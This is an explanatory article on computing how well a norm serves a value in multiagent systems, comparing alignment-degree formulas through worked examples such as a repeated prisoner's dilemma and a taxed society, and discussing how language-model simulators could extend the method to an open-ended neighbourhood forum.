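# Estimating how well a norm serves a value by simulating its consequences in open-ended environments

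## Norms, values and the idea of scoring one by the other

A multiagent system is a group of agents (people, programs or both) who act in the same environment and affect one another, such as traders on an online market or members of a forum. A norm is a rule for the group, such as a tax or a ban on quoting private messages. A value is a standard, such as equality or privacy, by which one state of the world is better than another. In research on multiagent systems, the alignment degree of a norm with a value is a number from -1 to 1 that expresses how far events under the norm move the world toward or away from states that are better by that value. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) sets out a way to compute this number. Sierra and colleagues first presented the method at a workshop in 2019. The computation is easy when a state of the world is a short list of numbers, but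 becomes hard when a state is a page of text about people and their past interactions.

### Norms and values

The word "norm" has two meanings in this field. *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) distinguishes conventions from prescriptive norms. Conventions, such as queuing at a bus stop, spread through a population without anyone imposing them. A designer or central authority imposes prescriptive norms, such as a bus company's fines for passengers without tickets. The alignment degree concerns prescriptive norms, since these are the ones somebody can choose, alter and compare before putting them into force. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Schloss Dagstuhl, 2015) describes the study of normative multiagent systems as combining models of obligations, permissions and prohibitions with models of interacting agents.

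A designer can implement a norm by regimentation or by enforcement, a distinction that *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) treats as a choice of architecture. Regimentation makes violation impossible, as when payroll software withholds a tax before the salary reaches the account. Enforcement leaves violation possible and relies on detecting and punishing it. Montes and Sierra regard regimentation as the extreme case of enforcement, in which the probability of detection is 1. However, certain detection stops violations only if the penalty outweighs what the violator gains. The distinction affects any score based on consequences, because under enforcement some of those consequences come from people breaking the norm.

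Values are more abstract than norms. Most of the work here follows the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as beliefs about desirable ends that apply across situations and serve as criteria for judging them. Because values are this general, they don't specify how to measure them in a particular situation. Equality in tax policy can mean redistributing wealth, in Montes and Sierra's example, while at home it can mean splitting the chores evenly. Someone therefore has to define what a value means in a given case before a norm can be scored by it.

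A norm's alignment degree for a value depends on how somebody has spelled out that value. The running example in *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023) is a mutual-aid app. The app's first community, a group of single mothers, took fairness to mean balanced give and take, so nobody should keep asking for help and never offer any. A later community, of volunteers helping older people, found that this reading went against its values, since the older people mostly asked for help and did not volunteer. This community took fairness to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. The same record of requests and offers could score well on one reading and badly on the other. Sierra and colleagues also attach each preference between states to a particular agent, so one norm can have different degrees for two people who both say they care about equality. They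 allow for averaging over people or values, but leave open which method of combining is right.

### Why a degree

Someone choosing between rules needs to know how well each one serves a value, though a simpler yes-or-no verdict would be enough for some purposes. A 20% tax and a 25% tax may both promote equality, and the person setting the rate wants to know which does so more and how much each harms other values. Montes and Sierra write their norms with adjustable parameters, such as the tax rate for each wealth group or the size of a fine, and search for the setting with the highest alignment degree. This search needs a quantity that rises and falls as the parameters change. They also measure how a set of norms tuned for one value performs on another, and a yes-or-no verdict would not show how much of the second value is sacrificed.

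The compliance rate is the obvious alternative measure and is much easier to collect, but it doesn't show whether a norm serves a value. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, observe that existing measures of norms deal mostly with compliance and the cost of enforcement. They argue that the field lacks measures of how far norms promote or demote values. One of their examples of misalignment is a vaccination requirement that remains in force after the pandemic has ended. Everyone might obey it whether or not it still did any good. A high compliance rate also doesn't show whether people have internalized the norm or merely fear the penalty.

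### States, actions and the salary tax

To assign a number to a rule, Sierra and colleagues describe the world as a labelled transition system, a standard model in computer science. It has a set of states, each describing the world at one moment; a set of actions; and a set of transitions, each made up of a starting state, an action and the resulting state. A path is a sequence of transitions in which each one starts in the state where the previous one ended.

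Their example of how a norm changes such a world is an income tax. In a country without taxes, a person who has an amount of money *x* and receives a salary then has *x* + salary. In a country that taxes income at 20%, the same event leads to a different state, in which the person has *x* + 0.8 × salary. If the person starts with 1,000 and earns 2,000 a month, the balance after one month is 3,000 without the tax and 2,600 with it. After twelve months with no spending, the balances are 25,000 and 20,200.

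The tax replaces one transition with another without forbidding anything, and the new transition may lead to a state that the untaxed world never reached. Other norms remove transitions. For example, a prohibition that software enforces perfectly deletes the forbidden transitions and every state that agents could reach only through them. In both cases, Sierra and colleagues call the result a normative world, which consists of the states and transitions that remain or arise once the norm applies.

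A score can only reflect what the description of a state includes. The example therefore can't show whether the tax serves equality, because its state holds one person's money and equality is a relation between people. The description would also need to include everyone else's balance and where the missing 400 a month goes. The later states are more equal if the money goes to poorer households, and less equal if it goes to the richest family in the country.

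If the description is adequate, the alignment degree is the average score of the transitions along the paths through the normative world. A preference function scores each transition from -1 to 1 by how much better the second state is than the first according to the value in question. A positive degree means that transitions under the norm tend to improve matters by that value, and a negative degree means that they tend to make matters worse. For choosing between norms, it is usually more useful to look at relative alignment, which is the degree of one norm minus that of another or of having no norm at all. If the value is equality, for example, a norm that contributed nothing would still have a positive degree in a society that was growing more equal anyway.

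Sierra and colleagues explicitly base their construction on the assumption that values are judged by outcomes, so a value's worth depends on the results of the actions that accord with it. Someone who holds that a norm can be right or wrong because of the acts it requires, regardless of the consequences, will disagree. The assumption lets researchers investigate how a norm and a value are linked. Montes and Sierra make the same assumption, and contrast their approach with earlier work in which the designer specifies, as an input, which values each norm supports. Sierra and colleagues also assume that norms steer behaviour by changing what actions lead to, through rewards and penalties.

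The remaining assumptions concern the environment. At any moment the world has one explicit state, which is the same for all agents. The vocabulary for describing that state, its ontology, is fixed in advance. The state changes only through admissible events and through actions that comply with the rules. These assumptions fit an online auction well but a neighbourhood badly. In the auction, a database holds the state, its columns stay the same from one bid to the next, and the software rejects invalid bids. The condition that actions comply with the rules is awkward even for the tax example, because it excludes anyone who successfully evades the tax.

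Within these limits, the calculation takes little computation. Sierra and colleagues tried it on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, round after round, to cooperate or defect. A state is a pair of numbers, the players' gains so far, and the norms are different taxes on those gains. Each round has four possible outcomes, so ten rounds allow 4<sup>10</sup> paths, a little over a million. They drew 20,000 paths at random for each comparison instead of going through them all.

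### What breaks when a state is text

Suppose a forum is considering a norm against quoting private messages without the writer's permission, and wants to know how well the norm serves privacy. Hardly any of the conveniences above apply in this case, where the state is the discussion so far plus what the forum's members know and have seen.

Nobody can list the forum's possible states, because the next post might be almost anything, and two differently worded posts may leave the forum in practically the same situation. Listing is already difficult in large formal worlds, where the states are at least defined. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023), which restates the alignment degree for a standard model of decision-making, concedes that listing all the paths in such a world is infeasible and that its version has not been tested empirically. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues,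 2025) distinguishes text environments with a bounded set of states, such as household games, from open-ended ones, such as a shopping site with its endless variety of products and searches. It also notes that a text seldom contains the whole state, even in bounded environments. A description of a room may omit what is in a closed drawer, but the contents still affect what happens when somebody opens it. Similarly, the forum's posts may not show that a member has read a leaked message and kept quiet about it. The forum therefore has no single explicit state that all agents share, and it has no fixed vocabulary, since a discussion can bring in new people, topics and grievances at any time.

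The transitions have no known probabilities either. Sierra and colleagues treat all transitions as equally likely, though they acknowledge that this is unrealistic. The simplification is tolerable in a game with four outcomes per round, but on a forum it would make a string of random words as likely as an apology. The norm also changes the probabilities. For example, it may lead people to paraphrase private messages instead of quoting them, and that change may determine whether the norm protects privacy at all.

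Montes and Sierra can measure equality with the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality computed from everybody's wealth. No variable in a discussion measures privacy, so a person or program has to read the text and judge how well it respects privacy, and judges differ. The norm needs interpreting too. *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield, 2024) points out that traditional normative agents work with norms in symbolic notation tied to a particular formalism, whereas people state and discuss norms in ordinary language. If a norm concerns quoting, for example, someone or some program has to decide whether a close paraphrase counts, because a transition table doesn't specify this.

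The proposed remedy is to use a language model in place of the missing transition table. A simulator is a model that produces the next state from the current state and an action. The Qwen Team, in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), describe something similar, a text generator that predicts what the environment will return next from the history of the interaction and the latest action. It covers seven kinds of digital environment, including command-line terminals and web pages. For social settings, Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, present Concordia, a software library modelled on tabletop role-playing games. Simulated people describe in plain English what they want to do, and a "Game Master", also built on a language model, decides the outcome and tracks chosen variables such as each person's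 money. Nobody needs to list the states or know the probabilities. One runs the forum many times with and without the norm and compares the results. Goyal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Causal*, discuss such simulations as "policy wind tunnels" for testing rules before deployment, but stress that any effect found in one initially holds only for the simulated community. Such caution is warranted, because when Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026), in *GlobeBench*, tested 20 models on predicting how an environment would respond to an action, the best succeeded on 49.57% of the tasks.

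The first step in estimating an alignment degree with a simulator is to choose the formula, because it determines what the simulator has to produce. The next is to decide how to describe the states and impose the norm on them. The simulator can then generate paths, which need checking against the environment they represent. The results of that check affect the choice of horizon, which is the number of transitions worth following. After that come scoring the states and estimating the error, both of which are needed to judge how far the alignment degree can be trusted.

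## The formulas and what each one measures

Every published version of the alignment degree starts from a set of paths through the normative world. The versions differ in how they score each path and combine the scores, and these choices can change which of two norms gets the higher degree.

### Averaging over transitions or over paths

Sierra and colleagues pool all the transitions. They add up the preferences for every transition on every path, then divide by the total number of transitions:

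alignment degree = Σ<sub>*p*</sub> Σ<sub>*d*</sub> Prf(*s*<sub>*d*-1</sub>, *s*<sub>*d*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*p*</sub> |*p*|

Here *p* is a path, |*p*| is its number of transitions, *s*<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the states along it, and Prf is the preference function. There are usually too many paths to go through, so Sierra and colleagues also give a sampled version. They draw *x* paths at random, stop each after *l* transitions, and divide the sum of the preferences by *x* × *l*.

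Barez and Torr build on the work of Sierra and colleagues, but their formula is slightly different. They first average the preferences within each path and then average the results over the *N* paths:

alignment degree = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*p*</sub> [ (1/|*p*|) Σ<sub>*d*</sub> Prf(*s*<sub>*d*-1</sub>, *s*<sub>*d*</sub>) ]

The two formulas can give different results when paths have different lengths. Suppose a norm allows two paths, one with a single transition scoring +0.5 and one with four transitions scoring -0.1 each. The pooled average is (0.5 - 0.4)/5 = 0.02, because the long path supplies four of the five transitions. The average of per-path averages is (0.5 - 0.1)/2 = 0.20, because each path counts once. A second norm whose transitions all score +0.1 would rank above the first under the pooled average but below it under the average of per-path averages.

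Both averages are valid, but the pooled average describes a typical transition and the per-path average describes a typical path. If each path is one dispute on a forum, a member who gets into a single dispute has reason to care about the per-path average. A moderator who reads every post mostly sees posts from long disputes, which count for more in the pooled average. The difference matters most when the norm affects the length of paths, for example by settling disputes sooner.

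The two formulas give the same number when all paths have the same length, which is a good practical reason to fix *l*. Some paths still end on their own before reaching that length, so someone has to decide how to fill the remaining transitions. Padding the short path above with three transitions in which nothing changes makes both formulas give 0.1/8, or about 0.01.

Both formulas also count every path once, as if all paths were equally likely. This assumption is unnecessary if the simulator produces paths with realistic frequencies, because likely paths appear more often in the sample and so get more weight in the average.

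### Why an average of changes shrinks

The most natural preference function is a difference. Suppose that a function *u* gives every state a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) for some value, and that Prf(*s*, *s*′) = *u*(*s*′) - *u*(*s*). On a path with three transitions, the preferences add up to

[*u*(*s*<sub>1</sub>) - *u*(*s*<sub>0</sub>)] + [*u*(*s*<sub>2</sub>) - *u*(*s*<sub>1</sub>)] + [*u*(*s*<sub>3</sub>) - *u*(*s*<sub>2</sub>)] = *u*(*s*<sub>3</sub>) - *u*(*s*<sub>0</sub>)

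Each state in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. The same thing happens at any length, so for a path of *l* transitions

average preference = [*u*(*s*<sub>*l*</sub>) - *u*(*s*<sub>0</sub>)] / *l*

The numerator lies between -1 and 1, so the average lies between -1/*l* and 1/*l*. If a norm raises *u* from 0.2 to 0.8, its degree is 0.6 when the path has one transition, 0.06 when it has ten and 0.006 when it has a hundred. A degree near zero may therefore reflect a long path rather than an ineffective norm. Degrees computed with different values of *l* are comparable only after each is multiplied by its own *l*. The degree also depends on what counts as one transition. Someone who models a forum post by post will get a much smaller number than someone who models it day by day.

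The formula also measures change only, so a norm that preserves a perfect state scores 0. Barez and Torr's driving example shows this. A self-driving car can be safe, unsafe or in an accident, and it can drive slowly or fast. Under the norm "always drive slow" the car stays safe, no transition changes anything, and the degree for safety is 0. Under the norm "drive fast when safe" the car can go from safe to unsafe, which scores -0.2, and from there to an accident, which scores -0.4. Barez and Torr report a degree of about -0.22 for this norm. (They say at one point that positive numbers favour the first of two states, but the example works the other way round, as does every formula here.)

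The slow norm comes out ahead, as one would hope. But we can learn very little from its score of 0, because a car that starts in an accident and stays there also scores 0 on every transition. So a norm that kept all cars wrecked would have the same degree for safety as one that kept them all safe.

The -0.22 is harder to assess because Barez and Torr mention "4 possible paths" without listing them. They may mean that the car keeps driving fast for two transitions, and each time either stays in its current state or gets one step worse. That gives four paths, with averages of 0, -0.1, -0.1 and -0.3, but their mean is -0.125. Weighting the paths by the transition probabilities they list (0.8 for safe to unsafe, 0.6 for unsafe to accident) gives -0.19. The -0.22 therefore illustrates the method, but a reader can't use it to check an implementation.

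Relative alignment, the degree of one norm minus that of another, solves part of the problem. It runs from -2 to 2, and a positive number means the first norm serves the value better. If the paths for both norms begin in the same states and have the same length, *u*(*s*<sub>0</sub>) cancels out, leaving the difference in *u* between the final states, divided by *l*. A norm that keeps cars safe then scores higher than one that lets them crash, even though the safe norm's own degree is 0. Relative alignment can't help if someone tests one norm in a peaceful community and the other in a community whose members are fighting each other.

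### Scoring states instead of changes

Another solution is to score states instead of changes. Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, keep the pooled average but use a preference for equality that depends only on the state after the transition. Their game starts from perfect equality, so they find it more useful to monitor the disparity that develops than to compare consecutive states. Nothing cancels, and the result is the average value score of the states visited. A society that stays perfectly equal now has a degree of 1, however long the path is.

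The next step was to drop the average over transitions as well. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, score only the last state of each path, and say plainly that this takes no account of how the system got there. They also score the state once for the whole society, from the position of an outside examiner such as a tax authority, where Sierra and colleagues start from each agent's own preferences. They consider this the more significant departure of the two. Montes and Sierra made the final-state version their general definition in 2022:

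alignment degree = E[ *f*(*s*<sub>*l*</sub>) ]

where *f* is the value score of a state, from -1 to 1, and E is the expected value over paths under the norm. In practice one samples many paths and averages the scores of their last states.

The table below shows the three measures for four invented paths of four transitions each. The preference is half the difference between value scores, because the full difference could reach 2.

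| Path | Value scores, starting state first | Average preference | Average score of states reached | Score of final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays excellent | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Stays terrible | -0.9, -0.9, -0.9, -0.9, -0.9 | 0 | -0.9 | -0.9 |
| Improves | -0.8, -0.6, -0.2, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Collapses and recovers | 0.9, -0.5, -0.9, -0.1, 0.9 | 0 | -0.15 | 0.9 |

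Only the average over visited states reflects the collapse in the last path. For some values, missing the collapse is a serious omission, since a good harvest at the end doesn't make up for a year of hunger. For others, the solution is to describe the state more fully. If a forum's state includes who has read a leaked message, deleting the message doesn't restore the original state, so even a final-state score will reflect the damage. Montes and Sierra also allow for scoring all the visited states. The designer must then choose how to combine the scores, perhaps by taking their average, or their minimum if the main aim is to avoid disasters.

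The average of changes and the final-state score rank two norms identically if both norms start from the same states and run for the same *l*, and the preference is half the difference in value scores. Relative alignment by average change then equals relative alignment by final state, divided by 2*l*. Under these conditions, the formulas differ only in scale and in what zero means. The average of changes is 0 when nothing has improved or worsened, while the final-state score is 0 when the final state is neutral.

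They can differ when the preference isn't a simple difference or when transitions have unequal weights. Sierra and colleagues suggest that some people may want to give the distant future more weight because it matters more. Montes and Sierra (2020) note that other fields usually discount it. With either weighting, the intermediate states no longer cancel, so the path affects the result.

Some later work adds up the scores without dividing the total. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the alignment of a path as the sum of a reward for each state and the action taken there. They study how to learn people's values from their choices, so they score paths and don't represent norms explicitly. A norm affects the transition probabilities, because an action that breaks it leads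 to one state if somebody detects and punishes the violation and to another if nobody does.

A sum suits quantities that accumulate. In the running example, a driver chooses a route, one of the values is sustainability, and each road segment uses fuel. Suppose one route has two segments that use 1.0 unit of fuel each, and another has the same two plus a third that uses 0.4. Each segment's score is the negative of its fuel use, so the second route has the better average (-0.8 against -1.0) even though it burns more fuel. The sum correctly ranks the first route higher (-2.0 against -2.4). However, a sum has no fixed range, and two norms can be compared this way only if their paths cover the same length of time.

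### The prisoner's dilemma by hand

Sierra and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma is small enough to compute exactly, without sampling. In each round, the players earn 6 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 9 and the cooperator earns nothing. Sierra and colleagues compare three norms: no tax, a proportional tax of one third on each round's gains, and an "incremental" tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9, but nothing from gains below 6.

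They try four preference functions for equality. The simplest ranks states higher when the players' accumulated gains, *x* and *y*, are closer together. It measures the gap as |*x* - *y*| divided by the larger of the two, and the preference is the gap before the transition minus the gap after it. The preferences along a path therefore add up to the gap at the start minus the gap at the end.

Suppose one player always cooperates and the other chooses at random. Sierra and colleagues don't state the opening balances, so this calculation starts both players at zero, as Montes and Sierra did for the same game in 2020, and counts zero against zero as perfect equality. If the random player cooperates in *k* of the ten rounds, the constant cooperator ends with 6*k* and the random player with 90 - 3*k*. Without a tax, the final gap is (90 - 9*k*)/(90 - 3*k*). When *k* is 5, the players have 30 and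 75, and the gap is 0.6. The average gap over all values of *k*, weighted by fair-coin probabilities, is 0.590. Since the gap started at 0, the preferences along a path sum to -0.590 on average, and dividing by ten transitions gives a degree of -0.059.

| Norm | Final gains if *k* = 5 | Gap if *k* = 5 | Expected gap | Alignment degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 30 and 75 | 0.600 | 0.590 | -0.059 |
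| Proportional tax | 20 and 50 | 0.600 | 0.590 | -0.059 |
| Incremental tax | 15 and 35 | 0.571 | 0.564 | -0.056 |

The proportional tax multiplies both players' gains by two thirds and leaves the ratio between them unchanged, so it can't affect this measure. The incremental tax does slightly better. Sierra and colleagues also rank the incremental tax first in this case, with the other two tied.

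All three degrees are negative because the game starts at perfect equality, which can only decrease. The lowest possible degree over ten rounds is -0.1, so -0.059 is more than halfway to the worst result. The relative alignment of the incremental tax with no tax is about 0.003. Multiplying by ten to undo the division gives a difference of about 0.03, which means the poorer player ends up with 44% of the richer player's gains on average under the incremental tax, compared with 41% under no tax. Detecting a difference this small takes many sampled paths, as a later section discusses.

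The incremental tax achieves this by making both players much poorer. With *k* at 5, the constant cooperator has 15 instead of the 30 they would have without the tax. The preference function depends only on the ratio, so its score still improves. Montes and Sierra's 2020 equality score has the same limitation. Two players who always defect get the maximum of 1, as do two who always cooperate, though the defectors earn half as much.

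The last of the four preference functions divides a player's gain in a round by the player's new total. It has little to do with equality, since it rewards the player's own gain regardless of what the other has. If the constant cooperator starts from zero, its first positive gain scores 6/6 = 1, the second 6/12 = 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. The same gains score 4/4, 4/8 and 4/12 under the proportional tax and 3/3, 3/6 and 3/9 under the incremental tax. These fractions reduce to the same values, so the three norms must tie.

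Sierra and colleagues report a different result for this case, with no tax first, then the proportional tax, then the incremental one. A positive opening balance would produce that order. With 1 already in hand, the first gain scores 6/7 without a tax, 4/5 under the proportional tax and 3/4 under the incremental tax. However, the same opening balance would also put no tax ahead of the proportional tax when the scoring player acts at random and the other always cooperates, a case where they report a tie. So neither kind of opening balance explains all the results. Because a ratio can be very sensitive to where a path begins, a published degree should come with its starting state.

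### The tax society

Montes and Sierra's tax society is the fullest worked example of the final-state formula. It has 200 agents, whose starting wealth is random between 0 and 100. At each transition, the government taxes each agent's wealth at a rate that depends on which fifth of the wealth ranking the agent is in. Ten of the agents always try to evade the tax. The government catches each evader with a probability of at most one half, and those caught pay the tax plus a fine. The money collected then grows by 5%, and the government pays it all out to the agents, including evaders, in set proportions for the five wealth groups. The norms are the tax rates, the payout proportions, the detection probability and the size of the fine.

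The value score for equality is 1 minus twice the Gini index, so perfect equality scores 1. Fairness here means that evaders end up poor, so its score is twice the proportion of evaders in the poorest fifth, minus 1. A third score multiplies the two, with a correction so that failing on both doesn't count as success. Montes and Sierra searched for the best settings with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the most promising candidates. They scored each candidate on 500 sampled paths of ten transitions. The best scores were 0.95 for equality, 0.93 for fairness and 0.66 for the combination. They also searched for the norms that maximized the lower of the equality and fairness scores.

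| Norms | Equality | Fairness | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes or fines | 0.34 | -0.59 | -0.22 |
| Best for equality | 0.95 | -0.28 | -0.26 |
| Best for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Best for the combination | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Highest lower degree | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The first row shows how much of a final-state score can come from the starting point. Wealth spread evenly between 0 and 100 has a Gini index of about one third, which gives an equality score of about 0.33 at the start. Of the 0.95 scored under the best norms for equality, only 0.61 is therefore due to the norms, and this is their alignment relative to doing nothing. The average-change formula would score the same improvement as 0.61/20, or about 0.03. Both numbers describe the same society, so a degree of alignment means little unless the reader knows which formula produced it.

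Montes and Sierra plotted where the evaders finished on a sample path. Under the best norms for equality, wealth ended up in a very narrow band, but most of the evaders became the richest people in the society. This could hardly have affected the equality score, since ten people somewhat above a narrow band barely move the Gini index. The search had worked correctly, because it was looking for norms that scored well on equality and it found them.

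The fairness score does not show that most evaders got rich under the equality norms. It counts how many evaders are in the poorest fifth, regardless of whether the rest are in the middle or at the top. The norms' degree of -0.28 means that, on average, 36% of evaders finished in the poorest fifth, against about 20% at the start. This absolute degree suggests that the norms are bad for fairness. But doing nothing scores -0.59, so the norms raised the score by 0.31 relative to that, which suggests that they are good for fairness.

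Anyone reusing these figures as a benchmark should also check the settings. In *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) reused the tax society and its value scores to search for norms that serve several values at once. They report a solution that scores 0.86 for equality and 0.80 for fairness, and consider it better than the 2021 results, which came from optimising one value at a time. But the printed solution catches evaders 92% of the time, although their description of the model keeps the limit of 50%, and its payout proportions add up to 276%, although the model requires 100%. The printed figures may be positions within a permitted range that still need rescaling. If not, the improvement comes from norms that Montes and Sierra's search excluded.

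The choice of baseline can also distort how much credit each norm receives. Montes and Sierra divide the 0.61 among the four norms using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that credits each member of a team with its average contribution over all the orders in which the members could join. Tax collection receives 0.50 and redistribution only 0.03. They infer that the wealth gap narrows when the government collects the taxes, before it pays anything back. This seems doubtful, because the best rates for equality are fairly similar across the groups (between 20% and 35%), and a tax that takes the same share from everybody leaves the Gini index unchanged. The likelier explanation is that "removing" the redistribution norm means resetting it to its baseline, which pays each group an equal fifth of the fund. Most of the equalising effect is thus already in the baseline, and the Shapley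 value attributes it to the tax that fills the fund.

Montes and Sierra described the baseline as a lack of regulation in 2021 and as a lack of evolution in 2022, meaning that the starting state never changes. The two are equivalent in the tax society, because nobody earns or spends anything outside the tax system. They differ on a forum, where people go on posting, quarrelling and leaking messages when no norm is in force, so we can't use the score of the starting state as the no-norm baseline. We also have to simulate the forum without the norm, from the same starting discussions and for the same number of transitions. Any error in either set of paths carries over into the relative alignment.

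## Describing open-ended states and imposing the norm

To simulate a forum with and without a norm, the modeller has to decide what a state contains, how much time one transition covers and how to impose the norm. The rules of a prisoner's dilemma settle most of these questions, but a forum has no such rules, and each decision can change the alignment degree.

The example from here on is a neighbourhood web forum, and all its numbers are invented. Its 300 members write about 40 posts a day. About four of those posts name a private person, such as a neighbour or a babysitter, rather than a councillor or a supermarket. Under the proposed norm, a post that names a private person is not published until a moderator approves it. Members mark such posts when they submit them, and the software holds every marked post for a volunteer moderator, who goes through the queue each evening. A member breaks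 the norm by failing to mark a post that names a private person.

The two values are privacy and open discussion. Privacy means that personal information about residents doesn't spread without their consent. Open discussion means that members can raise local matters and get answers while the answers are still useful. The two can conflict, for example when somebody posts that a named man is collecting deposits door to door for roofing work he never does, and the warning is delayed until evening while he keeps collecting. Each transition covers one day.

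### Free text, records and lists of changes

The simplest way to describe the forum at the end of a day is in free text. The description might be that a member accused Mr Hill of poisoning a cat, most replies doubted it, and someone copied the post into a chat group. The simulator that Li and colleagues trained works this way, whereas many earlier ones relied on categories designed for a single environment. Free text can include anything, but it is hard to count or compare the things it describes. If Monday's description gives the number of people who read the post and Tuesday's doesn't, we can't tell whether nobody read it on Tuesday or the simulator left the number out.

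A structured record has fixed fields, such as posts published, posts waiting, private persons named, readers and complaints. A program can check that every field is there and add up the numbers. But the record leaves out anything that has no field. If a post describes "the nurse with the red door on Mill Lane", the field for persons named stays empty, even though all the neighbours know who she is.

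The third format lists only what has changed since the previous state. This keeps it short, but omissions are hard to repair. If the simulator leaves out the copy in the chat group, every later state lacks it too. With a full record, the simulator has to repeat everything and may alter facts that should have stayed the same. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) compared the two formats on text games with GPT-4, then a leading model. Listing changes worked better when nothing should have changed, and full records usually worked better when something should have.

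Wang and colleagues also separate the direct result of an action from what the environment then does by itself. When someone turns on a tap, the direct result is that the tap is on, and the further change is that the cup in the sink fills up. When GPT-4 had to predict both at once, it tended to get the direct result right and leave out the further change. On the forum, the direct result of submitting a post is that the post appears, and the further change is the gossip that follows, which causes most of the harm to privacy. Asking the simulator about the two separately is therefore worthwhile.

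The formats can also be combined. In *SerenAI* (Babayev, Sinitsa and colleagues, 2026), a system for simulating professional workflows, each prediction contains the change, the resulting state, and labels for whether the step was valid and whether the process has ended. A checker can then compare the change with the new state to catch contradictions. For the forum, a reasonable choice is a structured record of everything the two values depend on, together with the full text of the posts and a list of the day's changes.

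None of these formats recovers facts missing from the text. Li and colleagues therefore gave the simulator a full description of the starting state in two of their environments, including things the agent couldn't see. The forum's simulator needs a similar record of who has read which post, who took a screenshot and who knows where Mr Hill works, hidden from the simulated members and the moderator. A moderator who knew about every screenshot would act sooner than a real one could, which would make the norm look better than it is.

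Much of a real forum's hidden state has to be guessed. For example, server logs record page views but not whether users took screenshots. It is safer to vary these unknown facts from path to path than to assume the same ones in every path, because how well the norm serves the value may depend on them.

### Why outcomes need probabilities

Treating all transitions as equally likely is at least well defined in the game Sierra and colleagues used, where each round has exactly four outcomes. When a state is text, the number of outcomes depends on how many ways there are to describe them.

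Suppose a member has drafted a post naming Mr Hill. Either the member takes the name out, which scores +0.4 for privacy, or the name spreads through the neighbourhood, which scores -0.4. With equal weights, the mean is 0. If the list of outcomes contains the second one twice, as "Mr Hill's name spread through the neighbourhood" and "soon all the neighbours were talking about Mr Hill", the mean becomes (0.4 - 0.4 - 0.4)/3, or about -0.13. With nine wordings of the bad outcome it would be -0.32, even though nothing about the forum or the norm has changed.

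Weighting each outcome by its probability solves this:

expected preference = Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × Prf(*s*, *s*′)

Here P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. If the member removes the name with probability 0.7 and the name spreads with probability 0.3, the expected preference is 0.28 - 0.12 = 0.16. Splitting the second outcome into two wordings with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.28 - 0.08 - 0.04, which is still 0.16. This calculation assumes that the preference function gives both wordings the same score, which depends on the scoring step.

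Barez and Torr suggest deriving such probabilities from the dynamics of the environment and the agents' policies (how they choose actions), but they don't do so themselves. In a simulation, the simulator has to supply the dynamics, and the simulated members supply the policies. Sampling repeatedly from the simulator then weights outcomes by their probability.

An evaluator can easily bring the equal weights back by accident. Asking a language model to list five things that could happen next and averaging their scores gives a rare event the same weight as a routine one. Removing duplicates from a sample causes a similar error. If the member takes the name out in seven of ten draws, all worded the same, and the name spreads in a different way in each of the other three, removing duplicates changes the mean from 0.16 to -0.2.

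### How long one step lasts

A round is a natural time step in the prisoner's dilemma, but a forum simulation can advance by the post, the hour or the day. Telescoping preferences sum to the total change however many steps there are, so their average shrinks as the steps get shorter. Suppose privacy on the forum falls from 0.8 to 0.5 over 30 days, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one transition per day, the average is -0.3/30 = -0.01. Half-day steps double the number of transitions and halve the average to -0.005. With one transition per post and 1,200 posts, the average is -0.00025.

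The length of a step also determines what the states can show. A post that appears at nine in the morning and disappears at six in the evening may leave no trace in the state at midnight, though 50 people have read it. The midnight state also misses the norm's main harm to open discussion, which is delay. By then the moderator has approved the warning about the roofer, and the forum looks as it would have without the wait. Shorter steps would capture the delay, but they require more calls to the simulator and create more chances for error. A one-day step suits a forum whose moderator works once a day, provided the record includes how many hours each post waited and how many people it reached.

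### Ways of imposing the norm

One way to impose a norm is to delete the actions it forbids, as Montes and Sierra did in 2020. On the forum, this means removing the option to immediately publish a post that names a private person, so every such post waits. The resulting degree measures how well the norm serves the value under perfect compliance.

Deleting an action doesn't specify what people do instead. Suppose a stricter norm banned naming private people altogether, and that without the ban 10% of posts name someone, another 10% hint at someone's identity, and the rest do neither. If we delete the first group and scale up the others in proportion, 11% of posts contain hints. If everyone who would have named someone hints instead, the figure is 20%. The simulator should therefore choose again, given that the action is unavailable, and posting nothing should be one of the options.

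Another way to impose a norm is to leave the action available and change its outcome, as the income tax does. On the forum, a member who names someone without marking the post could lose the right to post for a week if the moderator notices. In the tax society that Montes and Sierra simulated, a fine can make evaders poorer but can't deter them, because they always try to evade again. A score from such a model covers only the norm's direct effects on people who never change their behaviour.

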